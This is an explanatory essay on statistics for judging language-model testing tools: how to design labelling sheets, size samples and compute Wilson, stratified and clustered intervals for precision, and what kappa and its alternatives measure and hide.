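Agreement between judges means little unless each judge labels alone. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of about 0.5 in the first three rounds of labelling, about 0.9 in later rounds, and 1.0 after the labellers had discussed their differences. The 1.0 doesn't measure how clear the cases were, because the labellers had to keep talking until they agreed, however much they had disagreed at first.

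Discussion is still useful because a judge who missed a "not" will change their label once the other judge points it out. But a judge may also give way to someone more senior or more stubborn, and the final label looks the same in both cases. Keeping the original labels lets readers see how many of them changed during discussion.

NLPLego's kappas of 0.66 to 0.78 must predate the group discussions, since those were meant to remove every disagreement. The STP study's average kappa of 0.93 must also predate its discussions, for the same reason.

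Judges can also influence each other without meeting. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix visual software, gives the agreement between two reviewers before they resolved their differences, but notes that the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results and some calibration examples. A reviewer who knows roughly what share of cases the first one rejected may start to reject a similar share. For the same reason, reports that the judges discussed in training should not count towards the final agreement figure.

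### A labelling sheet for one report

The "brave" report shows how a sheet could avoid most of these problems. The judge first sees only the two sentences and the fragment, and answers the first three questions. The sheet then shows RoBERTa's labels and the change in probability, and the judge can't go back.

| Step | Question | Options | One judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the text clear enough to judge? | Yes; no; uncertain | Yes, "a attempt" is only a slip |
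| 2 | How should the new sentence compare with the original? | More positive; more negative; no clear change; uncertain | More positive |
| 3 | What is the sentiment of the fragment on its own? | Positive; negative; neutral; uncertain | Positive |
| 4 | Did the model make a mistake? | Yes, in the change; yes, in the fragment's label; yes, in both; no; uncertain | Yes, in the fragment's label |
| 5 | If not, why did the tool file the report? | Faulty text; negation; other | Left blank |

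The verdict comes from step 4. Any "yes" makes the report a true positive, and "no" makes it a false positive.

A second judge might reasonably disagree at step 2. People often call something "a brave attempt" when it has failed, so this judge could think the full sentence should be more negative. The second judge would then also see RoBERTa's jump towards "positive" as a mistake, and would choose "yes, in both" at step 4. The two judges would reach the same verdict despite reading the sentence in opposite ways. If the sheet had asked only for the direction, the researchers would have recorded a disagreement about the report.

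The guidelines still have to cover awkward cases. For example, these sentiment models choose only between "positive" and "negative", so they cannot label a neutral word such as "tv" correctly. One sensible rule is to accept either label for a neutral fragment and have the judge look only at the change in the sentence. Another rule might be equally defensible, but the researchers should choose one before labelling starts and publish it with the results.

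"Uncertain" also needs a definition. It should mean that the judge has reread the report and still finds two verdicts reasonable. Suppose the fragment is "quiet", which can be praise for a film or a complaint about it. The model labels "quiet" positive but scores "It's a quiet film" more negatively. Each output is defensible alone, but the two are hard to reconcile. Unless the guidelines explain how to treat such a case, "uncertain" is the right answer. A forced choice would be close to random but would look the same as a confident verdict.

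Letting judges answer "uncertain" also creates disagreements. The reviewers in *CUA-SWE* could answer "unknown", and many of their disputes were about whether something was unknown or had not happened. In *On the Limits of Scale*, the three authors put 17, 22 and 26 items in the category for bad or ambiguous ones. People evidently differ in how much doubt they tolerate. A few worked examples of "uncertain" in the guidelines would probably help more than a longer definition.

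The sheet has a separate question for the cause of a false alarm because people agree much less about causes than about verdicts. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared an LLM judge's labels for other models' answers with those of native speakers of 11 languages and two further models. Kappa was 0.85 to 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but 0.05 to 0.35 on the type of failure. Cho and colleagues' seven labels combine the verdict and the cause, so two people who both considered a report false would choose different labels if one blamed the altered text and the other blamed the comparison of outputs.

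More detailed scales also lower agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people who did not know which experimental condition they were labelling agreed on 84% of cases when judging whether a model had corrected an answer, but on only 68% when they made the same judgement on a five-level scale. A labelling sheet can still collect the finer detail that developers need to repair the tool, but the agreement figure published beside a precision estimate should be for the true-or-false verdict.

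## How many reports must be checked, and how certain is the result?

A tester who wants to know a tool's precision to within 5 percentage points needs to check at most 385 reports, whether the tool filed ten thousand or ten million. Getting within 2 points takes up to 2,401 reports. Both numbers apply only to a simple random sample, in which every report has the same chance of selection. Checking the first 385 rows of the tool's output instead could give a misleading estimate, because neighbouring rows often come from the same seed sentence.

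### The standard error

Suppose judges check *n* reports and confirm *x* of them. The estimated precision is *p̂* = *x*/*n*. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for scores that are either 0 or 1, as true-or-false verdicts are:

SE = √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

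The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If 374 of 400 reports are true, the estimate is 93.5%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the interval is 91.1% to 95.9%. The "95%" means that if testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true precision. The interval accounts for random variation in which reports are sampled, but not for mistakes by the judges.

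To plan a study, the tester picks a margin *d*, guesses the precision *p*, and solves for the sample size:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

| Expected precision | Reports to check for ±5 points | Reports to check for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 |

A precision of 50% requires the largest sample, so a tester with no idea what precision to expect should use the top row. The formula omits the total number of reports, which matters only when the sample is a large share of that total. For instance, if a tool filed 1,000 reports, checking 278 of them would be enough for the 5-point margin even at 50% precision.

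### Why the simple interval fails near 100%

The simple interval works badly for very precise tools. If all 50 reports in a sample are true, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This wrongly implies certainty that the tool never files a false report, since a tool with a precision of 94% would produce 50 true reports in a row nearly 5% of the time. If 49 of the 50 are true, the interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, although precision cannot exceed 100%.

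This happens because the formula calculates the standard error from the estimated precision. If a sample by chance contains too few false reports, the estimated precision is too high and the standard error is too small.

A larger sample can make the simple 95% interval less reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true value. For a true proportion of 0.5%, equivalent to a precision of 99.5%, it does so 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591 but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The difference comes from samples with exactly one false report, which make up about 15% of all samples of that size. The interval from such a sample just reaches down to 99.5% when the sample size is 591, but stops just above it at 592 and so no longer contains the true value.

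The simple 95% interval is also inaccurate in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

Both papers recommend the Wilson interval, among others. To construct it, the tester considers every possible precision *p* and keeps those for which the observed *p̂* lies within 1.96 standard errors. The important difference is that the standard error comes from *p*, not from *p̂*, so it doesn't vanish when every report in the sample is true. The US standards agency's handbook page, NIST's *Confidence intervals*, gives the solution, where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

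(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 50 true reports out of 50, the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%. For 49 out of 50, it is 89.5% to 99.6%.

As a shortcut, the tester can add two imaginary true reports and two imaginary false ones to the sample, then use the simple formula. For 374 out of 400, this means using 376 out of 404, which gives 90.6% to 95.5%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place. Brown and colleagues recommend a version of this method for samples of more than 40 because it is easy to calculate.

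NIST also describes an "exact" interval for samples with very few failures. It contains the true value at least as often as its confidence level indicates, but Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than necessary. Choosing between these alternatives matters much less than avoiding the simple interval.

The table of sample sizes has the same weakness, because it relies on the simple formula. Suppose a tester expects a precision of 95%, checks 73 reports and confirms 69 of them. The Wilson interval is 86.7% to 97.8%, so it extends nearly 8 points below the estimate instead of the planned 5. The tester can fix this by using the row for the lowest precision that the interval should include. For an estimate of 95% with a lower limit of 90%, the tester would use the 90% row and check 139 reports.

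### 135,328 bugs that nobody counted

Ji and colleagues list 135,328 bugs that NLPLego detected in ERNIE 2.0 on question similarity. Judges checked only a sample of NLPLego's 144,736 reports about this model and confirmed 93.5% of it, and 93.5% of 144,736 is 135,328. Ji and colleagues explain below their results table that the number is an estimate, but in the abstract they add it to the equivalent number for RoBERTa and write that NLPLego "successfully detects" 261,879 incorrect behaviours.

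The uncertainty depends on how many reports the judges read. Eight judges checking 100 reports each, with two judges per report, produce 800 verdicts on 400 distinct reports. But the paper does not specify whether the judges read 400 reports for each model or divided 400 reports between models, or even between tasks.

The published percentages suggest a sample of 400 for each model. 374 out of 400 is exactly 93.5%, and 367 out of 400 rounds to the 91.8% reported for RoBERTa. A sample of 200 could have given RoBERTa 91.5% or 92%, but not 91.8%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the 96.7% reported for ERNIE on sentiment doesn't quite match any whole number out of 400.

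If the judges read 400 distinct reports about ERNIE, and Ji and colleagues drew them at random, the Wilson interval for the precision is 90.6% to 95.5%, or 131,000 to 138,000 bugs. With only 200 distinct reports, the range would be 129,000 to 139,000 bugs. In either case, the sample can't support a figure more precise than "about 135,000".

The number of false reports is much less certain in relative terms. The estimate is about 9,400, but with 400 reports checked, the interval runs from 6,500 to 13,500. A developer planning to remove them could have about twice as much work at the top of that range as at the bottom.

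The sample also can't show that NLPLego is more precise on ERNIE than on RoBERTa. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 400 reports for each model, the difference of 1.7 points has a margin of 3.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

NLPLego filed 282,591 reports on question similarity and 5,447 on sentiment. These counts are easy to confuse with 261,879 and 5,301. If we weight each task and model by its correct number of reports, NLPLego's average precision is still 92.8%, but the estimated number of false reports across all three tasks rises from about 19,400 to about 20,900.

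Ji and colleagues publish no uncertainty intervals for their precision figures, an omission that is still common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating error bars, criticizes the literature on language model evaluation for largely treating scores as exact measurements.

### When the sample has strata

A simple random sample may contain very few reports of a kind the tester cares about. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the reports into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each.

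Cho and colleagues sampled LLMorph's violations from 324 strata, one for each combination of model, metamorphic relation and task. They tested three models and applied each of 36 relations to between one and four tasks, which gave 108 pairs of relation and task. They drew three violations from each stratum so that the relations with the most violations would not dominate the sample. The total was 967 instead of 972, presumably because a few strata had fewer than three.

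The 62% precision is an average over strata that differ greatly in size, so its interval may not be the roughly 59% to 65% that a simple random sample would give. One relation removes keywords from the text, which should change the answer. It produced about 9,100 violations, and 36 of them were sampled, so each sampled violation represents about 250. Another relation, for natural language inference, joins two hypotheses that both follow from the premise. It produced about 30 violations, and up to nine of them were sampled, so each sampled violation represents only three or four.

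Suppose there are two strata, each containing the reports from one relation. The first has 9,000 reports with a precision of 50%, and the second has 1,000 reports with a precision of 90%. The average of the two precisions is 70%. But only 5,400 of the 10,000 reports are true, 4,500 from the first stratum and 900 from the second, so a user who reads reports as they come will find a precision of 54%.

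To estimate the user's figure from a stratified sample, the tester weights each stratum by its share of the reports. If stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ of the *N* reports and has an estimated precision of *p̂*ₕ, the weighted estimate is:

*p̂* = Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × *p̂*ₕ

If the tester checked *n*ₕ reports in each stratum, the standard error is:

SE = √(Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × *p̂*ₕ(1 − *p̂*ₕ)/*n*ₕ)

In the example, the estimate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%.

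Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size is better for estimating overall precision, but equal samples are better for comparing relations. Suppose the tester has time to check 200 reports. If the tester takes 100 from each stratum, the weighted estimate has a margin of 8.8 points. Taking 180 from the large stratum and 20 from the small one reduces this to 6.7 points, because the large stratum contributes most of the uncertainty. But the margin for the small stratum alone grows from about 6 points to 13.

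Cho and colleagues mainly wanted to compare relations, tasks and models, so equal samples were reasonable. They could reweight their 967 labels to estimate the precision among all 99,099 violations. The result might be higher or lower than 62%, depending on whether the relations with many violations are more or less precise than the others. With three labels in each stratum, the estimated precision of a single stratum can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The errors in these estimates partly cancel when the tester combines hundreds of strata, but less so if a few large strata have most of the weight.

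The same method gives a margin of error for NLPLego's total. Each of the two models is a stratum, and their estimated bug counts add up to 261,879. If the judges read 400 reports for each model, the margin of error is about 5,100 in either direction.

### Many reports from one seed

The formulas so far treat verdicts as independent, which can be wrong if a tool builds many tests from one seed. NLPLego generated an average of 6.5 tests per seed for question similarity, 53 for sentiment and 72 for reading comprehension.

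Reports from the same seed tend to be true or false together. For example, Ji and colleagues found that NLPLego sometimes drops "the" before a plural noun when it reduces a question to its core. It then treats "the" as a removable phrase and puts it back to make a supposedly different question, which leads to a false report. If NLPLego also varies other phrases in the same question, it can repeat this mistake in several reports, and a judge who has checked one of them learns little from checking the rest.

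Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. They measure the similarity within clusters by the intra-class correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if two reports from the same seed are no more alike than any two reports, and 1 if all reports from a seed get the same verdict. For clusters of equal size *m*, the design effect is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Clustering multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. This factor follows from a more general formula in Miller, which starts with the ordinary squared standard error, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*, and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster. Each report shares its cluster with *m* − 1 others, and each such pair contributes on average *ρ* times as much as a report paired with itself, so the added terms total (*m* − 1)*ρ* times the ordinary value.

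Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent reports that would be equally informative. Suppose a tester picks 40 seeds at random and has judges check ten reports from each. If *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 reports are as informative as about 108 independent ones. If 93.5% are true, using the effective sample size instead of 400 widens the Wilson interval from 90.6%–95.5% to 87.2%–96.8%.

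A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some language tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three question sets, with and without accounting for clustering. The table converts the results into design effects and effective sample sizes.

| Question set | Questions | Clusters | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
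| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | about 710 |

MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and its design effect implies a *ρ* of about 0.28. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large, because it has many questions about each passage and the models' results on questions about the same passage are closely related.

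Even two reading comprehension tests can have very different design effects, as RACE-H and DROP do, so a tester shouldn't borrow a figure from another tool. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* similarly recommends that survey planners work out the separate effects of stratification, clustering and weighting instead of using an overall design effect from an earlier survey.

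The effect of clustering on a precision estimate also depends on how the tester drew the sample. If the 400 ERNIE reports were a simple random sample from all 144,736, the ordinary formula is valid for the precision of those 144,736 reports, however similar some of them are. Few of the 400 would share a seed anyway, because there are 40,430 seeds. The design effect becomes important if the tester first picks some seeds and then checks several reports from each. This is tempting because a judge who has already read a passage can check the next report about it faster.

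Clustering also matters when the question is how the tool would perform on new text. For reading comprehension, the judges checked every report that remained after merging, so the precision of those reports has no sampling error. But the seeds are only some of the passages and questions that Ji and colleagues could have used. Miller recommends treating the questions in any test as a sample from a much larger, imaginary population. On that view, the 98.1% precision for ALBERT has a margin of about 0.8 points if its 1,100 or so reports are independent. If clustering produced a design effect of 4, the margin would double to 1.6 points.

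Clustered standard errors don't work well when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, small clustered samples produced misleading intervals whether or not the standard error allowed for clustering. Only a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ worked at every sample size. Checking 1,000 reports from five seeds is therefore a poor plan, even with clustered standard errors.

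Where possible, it is better to draw reports at random from the whole list, or to check one randomly chosen report from each of many seeds. The second method needs weights, because otherwise a seed with one report counts as much as a seed with 50. The unweighted result is the average precision per seed, which can differ from the precision of all reports, as LLMorph's average over strata can.

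## What does kappa measure, and what can it hide?

Since a confidence interval for precision doesn't account for the judges' mistakes, many studies also report kappa as evidence that the labels are trustworthy. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) to separate real agreement from the agreement that two people would reach by chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

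Suppose two judges label the same 200 reports.

| | Judge B: true | Judge B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: true | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| Judge A: false | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

They agree on 170 reports, so their raw agreement, *A*ₒ, is 0.85. Some of this agreement would occur even if neither judge read the reports. Each judge labels 82.5% of them true. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, both judges would say "true" for 0.825 × 0.825 = 68.1% of the reports and "false" for 0.175 × 0.175 = 3.1%. Adding these gives the chance agreement, *A*ₑ, of 0.711. Kappa is then:

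κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.711)/(1 − 0.711) = 0.48

The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, so these judges got 48% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement statistics, gives two reasons not to rely on raw agreement. First, it depends on the number of labels. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Second, it depends on how common each label is. If two people each give one label to a random 95% of items and the other label to the rest, they will agree on 90.5% of items on average, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

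*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, describes a study in which reviewers judged whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 60% to 82.5% of cases. If each reviewer considered 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Without knowing what percentage the reviewers considered appropriate, a reader can't tell whether they agreed more often than they would have by chance.

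### Same agreement, different kappa

Now keep the 30 contested reports, 15 each way, and change only how the other 170 divide between "true" and "false".

| Both say true | Both say false | Contested | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 20 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.711 | 0.48 |
| 170 | 0 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.861 | −0.08 |

The judges disagree equally often in every row, yet kappa ranges from 0.70 to just below zero. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) treated this as a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*, and many researchers still call it one.

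This seems less strange when kappa is written in a form that Artstein and Poesio derive for judges who use each label as often as each other. In the middle row, when judge A calls a report false, judge B does too in 20 of 35 cases, or 57%. When A calls a report true, B calls it false in 15 of 165 cases, or 9%. The difference is 48 percentage points, and kappa is 0.48. So kappa here measures how much more likely B is to say "false" when A says "false" than when A says "true". In the bottom row, A calls 15 reports false and B agrees about none of them.

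When "false" labels are rare, kappa depends mainly on whether the judges give them to the same few reports. These labels are usually rare for a precise testing tool, because nearly all its reports are true.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a formula for how prevalence affects kappa when the judges' skill stays the same. Suppose each judge labels 95% of real bugs and 95% of false alarms correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of reports whatever the tool's precision, but the formula gives very different kappas at different levels of precision.

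| Tool's precision | Expected kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.14 |

If a developer improved the tool's precision from 90% to 99%, kappa would fall from 0.61 to 0.14 with the same two judges. Someone comparing the studies by kappa would think the judging had become much worse.

### 96.6% agreement and a kappa of −0.02

*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) studies which information in a bug report helps an AI agent fix the bug. People wrote these reports about faults in open-source software; they were not the output of a testing tool. Two of the researchers independently labelled the kinds of information in each of 500 reports and requests, 441 of which described bugs. They then calculated how well they agreed on whether each label applied. The table shows three of the 13 labels.

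| Information | Share of bug reports containing it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the problem | 100% | 96.6% | −0.02 |
| Environment, such as the operating system | 48% | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| File where the bug is | 5% | 93.4% | 0.19 |

The summary label had the highest raw agreement of the 13 labels but the lowest kappa, which was negative. With so few disagreements, kappa can be negative only if the two annotators never agreed that a summary was missing. After a third researcher resolved the conflicts, all 441 bug reports had a summary. The disagreements were therefore probably slips, and the low kappa is no cause for concern.

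Bruno and colleagues also attribute the low kappa for the file label to prevalence, but here I think it reflects a real problem. If the annotators used this label equally often, the published figures imply that when one found a mention of the file, the other found it only about 22% of the time. For the environment label, the figure is about 94%. Raw agreement is nearly the same for the two labels because most reports don't mention a file, and the annotators could easily agree about those.

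### Is a low kappa misleading?

Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's behaviour when one category is very common. They consider judges reliable if the judges can tell the categories apart, and judges who can't do this may still agree often on such data. They argue that the proper test in this case is whether the judges agree on the rare category.

Two judges who never read the reports and each labelled a random 92.5% of them true would, on average, both say "true" for about 171 reports, both say "false" for one, and disagree about the other 28. The counts in the table with no agreed false positives are almost the same, at 170, 0 and 30. Kappa is rightly near zero for both pairs of judges, because the sample contains no evidence that either pair can recognise a false positive.

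However, it doesn't show that they can't. If all 200 reports were real bugs, two competent judges who each made 15 careless mistakes on different reports would produce the same table. The sample has too few false positives for us to tell whether the judges are competent or guessing.

A larger sample would help, but it might have to be very large. Artstein and Poesio cite Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in text analysis, who recommends that every category be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If each judge calls a share *q* of the reports false, this requires about 5/*q*² reports. That means about 163 reports when *q* is 17.5%, but 2,000 when it is 5%, and both judges have to read all of them.

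It would be less work to give the judges an extra batch with many likely false positives, for instance from a transformation that often garbles sentences. The tester could mix these with the other reports without telling the judges which they are, then calculate kappa for the batch separately. The batch should not count towards precision, because it isn't a random sample. Its kappa might also overstate the judges' reliability, since a garbled sentence is easier to reject than a subtle change of meaning.

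### Statistics that don't fall with prevalence

Other researchers have tried to change the statistic instead. The simplest replacement is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, from a 1993 paper by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin on which the online notes *Kappa Variations* draw. It fixes chance agreement at 0.5, which for two labels gives:

PABAK = 2*A*ₒ − 1

PABAK is 0.70 for all three versions of the 200 reports. It is easy to calculate and doesn't penalise judges when the tool is good. But it is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it has all the weaknesses kappa was meant to fix. The two judges who never read the reports would score 0.72.

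The same idea works for more than two labels if chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels. But adding an "uncertain" option that neither judge uses would then raise the score from 0.70 to 0.78. Artstein and Poesio trace this objection to a 1955 paper by William Scott.

Gwet proposed a statistic called AC1, which defines chance agreement differently. Kappa treats every label as a possible guess, but people usually guess only when they don't know the answer. Gwet therefore counts agreement as chance only when at least one judge guessed. With two labels, a guess matches the other judge's label half the time, so the probability of chance agreement is half the probability that at least one judge guessed.

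Nobody can observe when a judge is guessing, so Gwet estimates it from the mix of labels. If *π* is the average share of reports that the judges call true, the estimated probability of a guess is 4*π*(1 − *π*). This is 1 when the judges split the reports evenly between "true" and "false", and close to 0 when nearly all the reports get the same label. Then:

AC1 = (*A*ₒ − 2*π*(1 − *π*))/(1 − 2*π*(1 − *π*))

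For the original 200 reports, *π* is 0.825 and AC1 is 0.79. With no agreed false positives, AC1 is 0.83.

Gwet tested AC1 on simulated data in which 95% of the items belonged to one category and each judge guessed on 5% of items. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true level of agreement, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 was bound to come closer to the "true" level in this simulation because that level came from the same assumptions about guessing. They also point out that 2*π*(1 − *π*) is the probability that two independent judges with the same label frequencies will disagree. As one label becomes more common, this probability falls and AC1 rises, even though agreement by chance becomes more likely.

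Their clearest example has two judges who each call 90% of items positive. They must agree on at least 80% of the items, and they agree on exactly 80% when they never call the same item negative. In that worst case, kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

AC1's estimate of guessing is also odd. If exactly half of a tool's reports are real and two experts label every one correctly, the formula implies that at least one expert guessed on each report. Gwet acknowledges that AC1 is most biased when the two categories are equally common. For a precise tool, though, the worse problem occurs when one category is much more common, because the judges who never read the reports would then have an AC1 of 0.84.

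A study can report agreement separately for each label instead of looking for a better single number. Agreement on "false" is twice the number of reports that both judges call false, divided by the total number of times either judge says "false". In the original example, agreement is 40/70, or 57%, for "false" and 300/330, or 91%, for "true". A reader can see from these figures that the judges have trouble with false positives.

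Agreement per label is not corrected for chance, so high agreement on the common label means little. Agreement on the rare label is more informative but less certain. The 57% comes from the 50 reports that at least one judge called false, and its 95% interval is roughly 43% to 70%.

The table compares the statistics, with the judges who never read the reports in the last row.

| Both true / both false / contested | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on "true" | Agreement on "false" |
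|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 85 / 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 85% | 85% |
| 150 / 20 / 30 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 91% | 57% |
| 170 / 0 / 30 | −0.08 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 92% | 0% |
| About 171 / 1 / 28, at random | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 93% | 8% |

Only kappa and the agreement on "false" give the random judges a low score, but neither can distinguish them from the judges in the row above. A study should at least publish the four counts in its two-by-two table so that readers can calculate any of these coefficients. Artstein and Poesio also recommend publishing the full table, so that readers can check for hidden disagreement about the less common categories.

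### More judges and more labels

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each judge's own label frequencies, so it can rise when one judge is stricter than the other, even if raw agreement stays the same. Suppose that in all 30 contested reports, A says "true" and B says "false". A now labels 90% of the reports true and B only 75%. Raw agreement is still 0.85, but chance agreement falls to 0.70 and kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.50. This is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti describe.

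Scott's pi, an older statistic, avoids this by pooling the two judges' labels before calculating chance agreement, and stays at 0.48. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling to find out whether other people following the same guidelines would produce similar labels. Cohen's version describes the two particular judges. Artstein and Poesio add that the choice between the two statistics rarely makes much difference in practice.

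Fleiss' kappa is for studies with more than two labels per report. For each report, it uses the share of judge pairs that agree. If three judges split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, because it pools everyone's labels. It doesn't depend on who gave which label, so it also works when different team members judge different reports, as long as every report gets the same number of labels.

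Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. It compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

With two labels and nothing missing, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi. It becomes more useful when judges can answer "uncertain". Suppose that in 20 of the 30 contested reports, one judge says "true" and the other says "uncertain", and that in the remaining ten, one says "true" and the other says "false". Alpha is 0.50 if every disagreement counts fully, but 0.61 if a disagreement involving "uncertain" counts as half.

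A drawback of this flexibility is that alpha depends on how much weight researchers choose to give each disagreement. Artstein and Poesio asked annotators to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha ranged from 0.122 to 0.998, depending on how they measured the difference between two answers. Researchers who use alpha this way should set the weights before labelling starts and publish them.

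### What "substantial" means

Many studies translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by their likelihood of having multiple sclerosis. The paper doesn't link any label to the reliability that a particular use of the data requires. On this scale, the three tables with 85% raw agreement would be "substantial", "moderate" and "poor".

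Researchers who analyse texts often apply stricter standards. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff first considered values above 0.8 good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 enough only for tentative conclusions, but later treated 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose. NLPLego's kappas of 0.66 to 0.78 are all "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but none reaches 0.8. Artstein and Poesio also favour 0.8, based on their own experience, though they call choosing a threshold "little more than a black art" and doubt that a single one suits every purpose.

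The words in the Landis and Koch scale are even less suitable for statistics other than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two statistics on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Vach and Gerke criticise this paper, and others that followed it, for applying the scale to AC1. For the original 200 reports, replacing kappa with AC1 would change "moderate" agreement to "substantial" even though the judges' labels would be the same.

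### Kappa has a margin of error too

A kappa from 200 reports is only an estimate of the kappa for all the tool's reports. *Kappa Variations* gives a simple formula for its standard error with *n* reports:

SE = √(*A*ₒ(1 − *A*ₒ)/*n*)/(1 − *A*ₑ)

For the original 200 reports, kappa's standard error is 0.087 and its 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.65, which ranges from "fair" to "substantial" agreement. A longer formula in Gwet also allows for the uncertainty in chance agreement, and gives 0.32 to 0.64. Two judges would have to read about 510 reports to narrow the margin to 0.1. Both formulas assume that reports are independent, as the ordinary interval for precision does, so the true margin would be wider if many reports came from the same seed.

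Kappa is hardest to estimate when the judges almost never agree on "false". For the table with 170 agreed true reports and no agreed false ones, the simple formula gives a margin of 0.36 and the longer one gives only 0.03. The small margin is misleading for the same reason as a precision interval of 100% to 100%. If the judges had agreed that three of those 170 reports were false, kappa would have risen from −0.08 to 0.08. The same change to the table with 85 of each would have left kappa at 0.70.

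Gwet warns that the variance formula Fleiss published in 1971 for kappa with several judges assumes no agreement beyond chance, which makes it unsuitable for confidence intervals. Some studies report only that kappa is significantly above zero. Cohen, whom Artstein and Poesio quote, called this "trivial" because people normally expect judges to do much better than chance.

### Agreement is not accuracy

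Kappa can't detect a mistaken rule that both judges follow. Suppose that 40 of the 150 reports both judges called true in the original table are really false alarms. Kappa is still 0.48, but the true precision is 20 points lower than it would be if those 40 verdicts were correct. PABAK, AC1 and the agreement for each label wouldn't change either, because they all use only the judges' labels.

Low kappa doesn't prove that judges are inaccurate either. The judges with a kappa of 0.14 on the 99% precise tool were each right 95% of the time. For estimating precision, the contested reports themselves are often more useful than kappa. In the original table, the estimate stays between 75% and 90% however the 30 contested reports are resolved, but the table doesn't limit how far mistakes shared by both judges could shift it.

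## Does a lower kappa show that sentiment is harder to judge?

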